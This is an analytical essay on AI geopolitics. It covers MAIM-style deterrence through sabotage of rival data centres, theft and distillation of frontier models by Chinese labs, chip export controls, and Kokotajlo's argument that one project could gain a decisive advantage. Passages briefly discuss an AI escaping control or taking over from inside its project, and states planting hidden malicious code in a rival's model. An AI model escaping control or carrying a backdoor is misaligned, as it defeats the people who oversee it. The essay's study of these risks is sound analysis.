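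The argument is roughly that a state with the only superintelligent AI could invent weapons that overwhelm all other states, perhaps including their nuclear forces. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back. They would also fear that it might lose control of the AI, which could be just as bad for them. So they would sabotage any project that seemed close to success. Expecting this, the leader would negotiate or not make the attempt. If this is right, the world could remain multipolar even with one state clearly ahead in AI, because that state could not safely turn its lead into a monopoly.

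The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps that gives the other side a chance to back down at each one. It starts with spying and covert sabotage, moves to open cyberattacks and then missile strikes on data centres or power supplies, and ends with attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argued that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the world, since AI projects depend on a few enormous data centres that a major power could damage. They separately argued that governments should make this arrangement more stable. Governments could agree on which projects are intolerable, let inspectors in, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Yudkowsky had already written in 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. His proposal began with an international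 agreement to halt frontier development, whereas MAIM is supposed to start without one.

Despite the name, it doesn't work like nuclear deterrence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple model of the nuclear case. Suppose a first strike costs *I* and has a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal, and that the attacker suffers damage *D* if it fails. The prize at which striking is as good as waiting is

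V* = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

If a strike loses the attacker 1 unit of value and retaliation for a failed strike loses it another 100, the prize has to be worth 102 units for the attacker to break even when the chance of success is one half, and 910 when it is one tenth. Weapons that can survive an attack lower the chance of success, which makes waiting the sensible choice for both sides.

In an AI race, according to the same paper, nobody has a credible second strike. If the leader's AI does what it is told, the follower is dominated and cannot retaliate. If the AI escapes control, the follower is ruined too. This is a good reason to expect a follower to act early. It also means that MAIM has to stop the project in advance, which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. In response to critics who found MAIM unlike MAD, they say that it does not need retaliation,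 or even a known culprit, because repeated failures hold a project back even when their cause is unknown.

### Can rivals see the threshold coming?

A threat to act in advance works only if those making it can tell when to act. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research with no human help. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research, and expects the process to last months and be visible from outside.

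*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, objects that this line comes too late and is too vague. By the time a fleet of automated researchers is running, there is very little left to interrupt. And because each new model speeds up its developers only a little more than the last, a country can approach the line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. The evidence from Anthropic supports the second point. Even with access inside the company, METR could only estimate the speed-up within a wide range, and a foreign intelligence service would need a more precise estimate without that access.

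Chips and data centres, which spies could count, may be poor guides to AI progress. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model built relatively cheaply. Arnold adds that work is spread over many labs and sites, and that rivals have good reason to hide how advanced they are. An observer might miss a breakthrough, or might attack because it saw China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. Each side may also fear that the other is about to attack by mistake, which gives it a reason to attack first.

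Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI replies that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish what it cannot see, and it needs the inspections to see it. The Baruch Plan had a similar difficulty, since the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while the United States still had the bombs.

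Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not require precise lines. The United States has hinted that it might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. It has not specified how devastating, yet no one has tested the threshold by taking down its power grid. They add that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that the other side would learn where the line is from early, mild sabotage.

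The power grid is not a very good comparison, because a blackout is obvious. It is unclear how the United States would respond to one, but in the AI case it is also unclear whether anything has happened. Delaney makes a better point about timing, which is that China will miss progress that is too fast, while the United States may never gain a decisive advantage if progress is too slow. A takeoff that lasts months to years would leave China time to notice and still give it a reason to act.

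The first Soviet atomic test was easier to detect than a successful AI training run would be, because a training run leaves no radioactive debris. The CIA was badly wrong about the date of the first Soviet bomb, but an American aircraft collected debris from the test within days.

### Would sabotage work?

MIRI doubts that sabotage can do more than delay an AI project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Destroying hardware thoroughly by cyberattack is also hard. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, teams playing the United States and China have commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. War games are weak evidence about real attacks,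 but they suggest that people who think through the problem don't find an easy way to stop a rival.

Developers could also make themselves harder to hit by building data centres underground or spreading training over many sites, as Wildeford and Delaney mention. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that current data centres are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily, that states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years, and that defending against all of this would cost a project so much that it would fall behind. Delaney also describes a subtler kind of sabotage, in which China plants hidden malicious code in an American model or merely claims to have done so. The United States might then not dare to use the model in its armed forces.

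Even sabotage that works may fail to deter. Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, pointed out that a state which stops its project loses the project, and so does a state which carries on and has it sabotaged. In simple terms, a state with a chance *p* of getting through and winning a prize *G* will carry on if

pG > (1 − p)C

where *C* is how much worse off it is after being sabotaged than if it had stopped. If *C* is close to zero, almost any chance of success is enough. It isn't quite zero, because a state that stops early keeps the money it would have spent. But a deterrer who wants to raise *C* substantially has to threaten something besides the AI project, and then it is threatening a wider war.

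Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to divert resources from research to defence, and if it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would know it was determined to race. This is a fair answer, but it accepts that MAIM might only slow the leader down. Whether a delay is enough depends on how far behind the others are. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If that is still roughly right, sabotage that delayed the United States by six months would erase its lead, provided the United States did not delay China in return.

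A real attack on data centres came in March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that Iran hit facilities belonging to Amazon's cloud business. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, thinks the drone strikes were meant to discourage people from building AI infrastructure in the Gulf, and that they failed. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, Iran had the broader aim of restoring deterrence by hurting America's allies, using up their air defences and imposing economic costs.

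Iran's strikes show that data centres are vulnerable and that at least one government is willing to attack them, although Wildeford and Delaney had written a year earlier that countries considered such strikes unacceptable. But Iran was already at war, and neither it nor the two small states whose cloud facilities it hit had nuclear weapons. An unprovoked attack by China on an American training site would be a very different decision.

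### Would it escalate?

The history of the atomic bomb gives little support to the idea that states will attack a rival's weapons programme before it succeeds. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme even when it had atomic weapons and the Soviet Union had none. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, observes that states have rarely struck to stop a rival's weapons, even when it would have made strategic sense, and that North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop it. He concludes that MAIM needs common knowledge. Each side must believe that superintelligence is near, that the other side believes it too, and that the other side will act.

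Hendrycks and Khoja prefer the example of American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. But Iran, unlike the countries that matter most in AI, could not reply with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer a risk of American domination later to a risk of nuclear war now, and so be deterred from sabotage.

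*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also says it is hard to imagine either superpower going to war over an activity that looks harmless. It predicts that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. But it does not rule war out, because the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to avoid a smaller shift in power, and an obvious intelligence explosion in a rival's data centres might provoke the same response. Secret cyberattacks could increase the danger, because a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its own systems were compromised.

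The danger also depends on which options short of a missile strike are available. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. This is why Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects too heavily. They think that most of the escalation risks critics describe come from the race itself and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that clear warnings and agreed steps would at least make an attack less sudden. They admit that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might turn to outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing from the leaders.

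They are probably right that the risk exists anyway, but that does not mean their proposals would reduce it. A government that publicly commits to sabotage may find it harder to back down after a false alarm, and one that leaves its data centres vulnerable has to trust its rivals to do the same.

In December 2025, Delaney estimated the probability of each step in the argument. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gave a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are personal guesses, and the last two depend on each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back. A six-month delay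 would also not create a lasting balance of power, which would need a way to check that nobody was secretly trying again.

### Restraint and resilience instead

Several critics share the aim but would use a different method. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, because outsiders can monitor factories and buildings more easily than a model's abilities. However, this would also delay many of the benefits of advanced AI.

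RAND's researchers have moved away from threats of sabotage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, proposes mutual restraint and assurances between the United States and China. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against whatever weapons a rival's AI might produce. A country that expects to survive its rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack beforehand. The strategy is inspired by the measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

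This approach is close to the opposite of MAIM, which depends on projects remaining vulnerable. It relies more on defensive technology, and no one knows whether a country could withstand an opponent's superintelligence. But spies would have an easier job, because they would not have to identify the right moment for an attack.

The choice also affects theft, since much of the security that keeps saboteurs out of a lab also keeps out thieves. Delaney suggests that someone who favours MAIM should not want labs to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. In a reply to Wildeford and Delaney, one defender of the proposal counted the theft of model weights as arguably a kind of maiming attack, since it narrows the gap between states. A leader that stayed open to sabotage for the sake of stability would therefore probably have its models stolen too. That would help keep the two superpowers level,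 but it would also let anyone else who could break in take the most capable AI.

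## Theft, leaks and copying of frontier models, 2023–2026

A country that falls behind in AI can try to copy the leader instead of sabotaging it. Between 2023 and 2026, someone leaked the weights of a Meta model, Chinese companies gave away the weights of some of their best models, and the American government accused six Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models. The best Chinese models mostly stayed within a year of the best American ones. It is hard to tell how much copying contributed to this.

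### What each route passes on

| Route | What the receiver gets | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or leaked weights | The whole model as it was that day | Chips to run it at scale, the method behind it, the leader's next model |
| Open release | The same, legally, often with a technical report | Chips, and anything the developer kept back |
| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities | A strong model of its own to start from, and abilities the answers don't reveal |
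| Staff and published ideas | The method | Chips, data and the time to train a model |

A thief who gets the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to run the model. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at only four bits each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, and it takes 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips just to hold them in memory. That is enough for one working copy, but a state that wanted to run a huge workforce of AI researchers would need far more. The weights also don't show how the developer produced them, so the thief may not be able to build a successor.

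Like theft, an open release gives others a model's weights, but the developer chooses whether and when to release them and can keep a better model for itself.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The developer puts a large number of questions to the teacher, records the answers and adjusts the student to make those answers more likely. In mathematical terms, the student minimises the average of

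−log q(y | x)

where *x* is a question, *y* is the teacher's answer and *q* is the probability the student gives to that answer. The average is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Perfect distillation would therefore reproduce the teacher on the kinds of question the developer asked, but nothing in the procedure pushes the student beyond the teacher. A student can still overtake its teacher if its developer adds other training.

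Ideas take longer to use than a copied model because the receiver still has to train a model. But they stay useful for longer, since a good method can be used to train several generations of models. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work, but not into the systems that held the models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers.

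### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Hobbyists were soon running the smallest version on laptops. In March a Stanford group with research access trained that version on 52,000 examples it had generated with an OpenAI model. The resulting model, Alpaca, cost less than $600 to make and followed instructions much as the OpenAI model did.

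Meta could not get the weights back, but the leak did not let anyone catch up with the leading developer, because LLaMA was not the leading model. OpenAI released the much more capable GPT-4 that same month. Meta gave away LLaMA's successor in July 2023, so it can't have valued keeping LLaMA exclusive very highly.

Theft of the world's best model would be more serious. No case had been publicly confirmed by late 2026, although a successful thief would have every reason to keep it secret. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model, but this is a judgement about ability that no public case has tested.

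### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1, a cheap reasoning model that surprised American officials, with open weights on 20 January 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), compares the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap was about 26 points in September 2023. R1 cut it to about 3, but it had grown to about 9 by November 2025. These figures are approximate because SCSP read them off a chart.

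DeepSeek said that training V3, the model underneath R1, cost $5.6 million. American officials later called the figure misleading because it left out the cost of data they alleged DeepSeek had taken from American models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training rewards the successful ones. DeepSeek published the method, so ideas also flowed from the follower to the leaders.

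### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps) in tests by the evaluator Arena. Kimi K3 also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's wider text ranking, and cost 40% less. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* placed it just behind Fable 5 and Sol on many benchmarks. Moonshot planned to release the weights on 27 July.

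*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes that test AI, found that K3 was much worse at hacking than the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best American models. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best American models managed to run code of their choice on the target in about 20 cases, but K3 never did.

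The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain the weakness. This makes some sense, because the institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, but ordinary customers face them, so a model trained on the outputs customers receive has fewer hacking answers to learn from. Moonshot may also have put less effort into hacking. Not all Chinese developers shared this weakness for long. At the end of September, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported Anthropic's warning that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos because of that ability, so Z.AI probably developed its model's hacking ability largely on its own.

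Within a week of K3's release, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5 through large-scale distillation (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said the government had found watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. Some researchers objected that there was no evidence for the accusation, and some of them pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September.

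Fable 5 came out only in June, which limits what Moonshot can have taken from it. A few weeks is too short to collect a mass of answers and train a model of K3's size on them from scratch. If Kratsios is right, Fable 5 probably contributed to the last stage of K3's training, when a developer teaches an already capable model to write software, use tools and follow instructions. That could make K3 much more useful, but Moonshot would still have needed a very strong model to start from.

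### The September 2026 advisory and the replies

In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms of use and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique, but objected that the Chinese companies had used it without permission and on an industrial scale, and had made it the core of their development strategy.

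Anthropic had already published some figures, which SCSP collected. Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude over about six weeks in spring 2026, or some 650,000 a day, to operators connected with Alibaba. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. SCSP warns that the counts cover different periods and that nobody has verified them independently. SCSP also reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release, which suggests that a follower can begin copying a new model almost immediately.

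Beijing rejected the advisory the next day. The Foreign Ministry called the claims unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*), and its spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to the country's own technological strength (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, accused Washington of a double standard, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The companies said less publicly. SCSP notes a denial from Alibaba, but it concerned a separate allegation about chip supply.

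The Commerce Ministry is right that the technique is common, but this doesn't answer the charge that the companies used it without permission. The advisory's account of DeepSeek is also weak. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic didn't release one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, until late September 2025. Most of the others also came out after R1 first appeared in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek kept updating both, but only a few older OpenAI models on the list could have helped train the original R1.

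### How much of the catching up was copying?

Fedasiuk thinks many people in Washington overrate distillation. In his view, it helps Chinese companies get a model to start reasoning, but these companies also do serious research of their own, such as R1's reinforcement learning and Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating AI agents. He concludes that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

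DeepSeek trained V3 on about 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion tokens of distilled answers would be less than 0.1% of the training data. However, a small amount of well-chosen data can change a model's behaviour a great deal, as the 52,000 examples used to train Alpaca did, and a good answer from a leading model is far more useful for training than an average page from the internet.

Benchmark scores also cannot separate Chinese engineering from copied abilities, as SCSP warns despite its alarm about distillation. A fairer test would be to see what happens to Chinese models when copying becomes harder. The first such evidence came in November 2026, when the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but had fallen behind schedule. One person familiar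 with the matter said the delay was partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective.

If that is true, Z.AI relied on distillation enough that losing it delayed a flagship model. But this is one anonymous account of one model, and Z.AI released another model, GLM-5.4, in the same week. Z.AI says a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model match models three or four times its size. Copying has probably saved Chinese companies some months and a lot of money, mainly in the later stages of training, and they would probably be strong competitors without it. Nobody has published data good enough to give a percentage.

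### The gap in months and in computing power

The research group Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. Later estimates vary:

- CAISI, the American testing institute, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.
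- The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, gave a range of three to twelve months in *Red Lines*, a 2026 report that Huxiu (2026) published in Chinese.
- Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, wherever they came from, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.
- The British institute estimated four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, as The Decoder reported.

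Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's annual AI Index found the performance gap between U.S. and Chinese models had largely closed. A small difference in scores can still mean a lead of several months. After Kimi K3 came out, Fedasiuk argued that China had caught up, and *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, from the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

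That estimate of the lag seems too short. SCSP quotes scores of 163 for Fable 5 and 158 for K3 on Epoch AI's index. In Epoch's comparison of open and closed models, 8 points corresponded to about four months. At that rate, the 5-point gap would be about two and a half months. K3's results suggest a longer lag in hacking. These estimates also leave out models that American companies use internally and have not released.

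The difference in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI's estimates of the computation that went into training some models of 2025 are as follows:

| Model | Developer | Training computation (operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145 |
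| Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |

Epoch labels the last three estimates speculative. Even so, R1 equalled Grok 3 with roughly a ninetieth of the computation, and Kimi K2 Thinking came within 5 points of GPT-5 with about a sixteenth. Either better methods or copying would produce this pattern. Copying would do so because a follower can skip experiments that the leader had to run. A shortage of chips did not keep Chinese models far behind in 2025.

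A gap in computing power could matter more if AI does most of the research. If two countries have equally good models but one can run sixteen times as many copies, that country has an advantage, since each copy may be working on the next model. The computation used in one training run also doesn't measure how many chips a country has for experiments and customers, so the two countries could differ by more or less than the table suggests.

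### Safeguards and chip controls

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American companies detect suspicious use, share what they learn with one another and with cloud providers, and subtly change their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. The last measure could hurt honest customers if a company mistakes them for distillers.

Fedasiuk doubts that anyone can enforce a ban on distillation, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He wants the United States to instead sanction companies that commit large-scale fraud to get access. He also warns that making American models impossible to distil would protect two or three leading companies at the expense of every other developer. A measure that keeps China behind might therefore concentrate the American market.

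Chip export controls limit access to computing power, which someone who has copied a model still lacks. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. The US Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said in its announcement that companies should not be able to get around restrictions on shipping chips by using them remotely.

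According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already do so must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027. The rule also requires licences for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying American companies.

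"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 760 H100 chips reach that limit. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 chips with the same rating, almost three times the limit. At 40% efficiency, 760 H100s would take about five months to do the training computation for Kimi K2 Thinking and about seven years for GPT-5, by Epoch's estimate of its computation. The limit therefore allows ordinary business use and small models, but a Chinese company could hardly train a new frontier model without a licence.

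The same rule abolished an export control category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. Stealing weights is still illegal, but American export policy now relies much more on controlling the chips needed to train and run models than on controlling the models.

Moonshot is especially exposed. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers providers outside China. The Business Times' sources said that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas computing, and that the rule could delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes the chip rule and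 the measures against distillation as a simultaneous squeeze. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

Slower releases widen the gap even if each new model is only as far behind the leader at release as the last one was. Suppose a company's model is three months behind the leader when it comes out. If the next one comes out six months later, the company is nine months behind just before that release and six on average. With a year between releases, it is fifteen months behind at worst and nine on average. The gap between the two countries would grow less than this, because several Chinese companies release models at different times.

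These are forecasts about a rule that is only a few weeks old. The government may grant licences, companies may find other chips, and the people who spoke to reporters may want the rule to look harsh or harmless. Past controls did not stop R1 or K3, but releasing one excellent model on scarce chips is easier than keeping up with a leader that is speeding up.

### Copying from a leader that is speeding up

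Copying can stop a gap from growing without closing it. Suppose the leader has doubled its pace. A follower that works alone at the old pace falls further and further behind. If it can also copy whatever the leader had seven months ago, the gap never exceeds 14 months' worth of progress at the old pace. The general rule is

gap in capability = leader's pace × copying delay

The leader is still seven months ahead, but it now makes twice as much progress in that time as it used to. If its pace doubled again, the gap would equal 28 months of progress at the original pace. To stay as close in capability as before, the follower would have to halve the copying delay each time the leader's pace doubled.

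A follower may be able to shorten some parts of the delay easily. It can start collecting answers on the day a model comes out, and its own AI can help with the research. Training takes longer, especially with few chips. The leader can also lengthen the delay, because distillation is possible only once outsiders can use a model. If the leader keeps its best model for its own research for six months, it adds six months to the delay. It would give up revenue, but the faster AI research goes, the more the head start is worth.

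Stolen weights could briefly close the gap between two countries' AI. If Chinese spies took the best American model, as they do in the scenario *AI 2027*, both countries would have equally good AIs to do research. The country with more chips could run more copies, so it would probably pull ahead again, and the thief would have to steal the next model too. Stolen ideas might help for longer, but the country with more chips could test them and get results faster.

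A follower that stays a fixed distance behind the leader may still be able to prevent a unipolar outcome. The Soviet bomb, which spies helped to copy, could deter an attack without being as good as the latest American one. If AI works the same way, a follower a few months behind could check the leader once its own systems were good enough for defence or retaliation. But if the more capable side can reliably defeat the less capable one, copying protects the follower only as long as the leader needs more time to turn its advantage into control than the follower needs to copy.

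## Kokotajlo's argument that shared progress can still produce a dominant project

Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one AI project could come to dominate the rest even though copying helps followers stay close to the leader. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he gave at least a 30% chance that one AI project, or one AI, would become able to take over a world in which many projects were advancing together. He later found a serious mistake in how he had measured a lead, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021). Correcting it reverses much of the argument.

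### The 2019 argument

Kokotajlo's "soft takeoff" is close to a global takeoff, with continuous growth across many projects. He borrowed the picture from Paul Christiano, who expected the future to be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. People who held this view often concluded that nobody would gain a decisive strategic advantage, because some rival would always be only slightly behind. Kokotajlo accepted the picture but not the conclusion. He reasoned as follows:

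1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else in technology could have conquered the world.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years is worth as much as 30 years was then.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common, so an AI project could easily have one when the takeoff begins.
4. The project could keep its lead for a few years by hoarding its discoveries, because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research.
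5. One project could therefore become able to take over the world without ever innovating faster than everyone else combined.

The 30% is the chance that a project would be able to take over the world, whether or not it did so. Kokotajlo worried that an AI with the wrong goals might take over from inside the leading project, but he did not expect a human group to do so. A project that had made its AI safe might hold back and help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

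In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff, with huge investments or government funding. They keep using public research but stop sharing their own. The best project starts a year ahead of the next, and spying, sales and leaks cut its lead to six months. Kokotajlo compared this to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the pace of that period, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. It reaches the 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

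### Military strength on the Elo scale

To support the first step, Kokotajlo borrowed the Elo rating system from chess. If there are no draws, a player rated *d* points above an opponent wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A difference of 400 points gives about a 91% chance of winning, and 300 points gives about 85%. Kokotajlo guessed that Germany was about 400 points above Poland in 1939, and that the Axis powers were about 300 points below the rest of the world combined in 1941. He also put the Germany of 1939 about 400 points above the entire world of 1910, and thought that several times in the past three centuries the strongest state had held a similar advantage over the world of 30 years earlier.

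These ratings are guesses, and Kokotajlo said he was no historian. His evidence was mostly about weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years, and later ships made the steamships obsolete. He thought that planes in a dogfight against aircraft 30 years older would be limited only by their ammunition. He also argued that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not stood in the way.

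One reader objected that the German army of 1939 depended on fuel and materials that the world of 1910 could not have supplied, so its tanks would have run out of fuel. Kokotajlo replied that the army would have conquered western Europe first and used its industry. The same reader pointed to Afghanistan, where the United States faced fighters armed largely with leftovers from the Soviet war of the 1980s and still suffered a political defeat. Kokotajlo agreed about Afghanistan but was not sure what it implied for AI.

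A single rating is a poor measure here because it combines two different skills, destroying an army and governing a conquered country. Thirty years is plausible for destroying an army but much less plausible for governing a country. New weapons also spread quickly among countries with the industry to build them. For example, Germany launched its first modern battleship only two years after Britain launched HMS Dreadnought.

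### Hoarding discoveries

Kokotajlo used a toy model to show how a project could pull ahead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. Each project makes discoveries at its own rate and chooses whether to publish or hoard them. It can use everything in its own hoard and everything public. Suppose there are twenty projects that all hoard, and the leader makes ten discoveries a year while the others make nine each. The rivals together make 171, but the leader's lead over each of them still grows by one discovery a year. If having more ideas makes a project better at research, the gap widens faster.

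Christiano objected that firms can also pay to use one another's private discoveries. A project that refuses to sell its discoveries has less money for chips and for other people's technology, so it falls behind. The problem is worse in a fast-growing economy. If the economy doubles every year, investors whose wealth doesn't grow have an eighth of their original share after three years.

Kokotajlo thought patient backers could fund a project for long enough. He pointed to DeepMind, which had gone years without a profit, and suggested that a government could pay for a secret project by taxing the growing economy. Another reader noted that a company can sell AI services without selling the methods behind them. Leading AI companies now do roughly this, although competitors can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation.

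Kokotajlo argues that leaks would not keep up with faster AI research, because spying depends on people and institutions that would not become 10 to 100 times faster. His example is the Soviet bomb, which took four years despite the spies in the Manhattan Project. This supports the claim that stolen knowledge takes time to use more than the claim that secrets are easy to keep.

Kokotajlo also had to explain why no country had managed to keep the Industrial Revolution to itself. Britain tried, with laws against exporting machinery and against the emigration of skilled workers, but spies and entrepreneurs got the knowledge out. He argued that a whole economy leaks far more information than one AI project, and that Britain had to keep its secrets for decades, while an AI project would have to keep them for only a few years or months.

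AI projects leak, or at least their rivals can work out what they did. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, using limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other labs produced their own within months.

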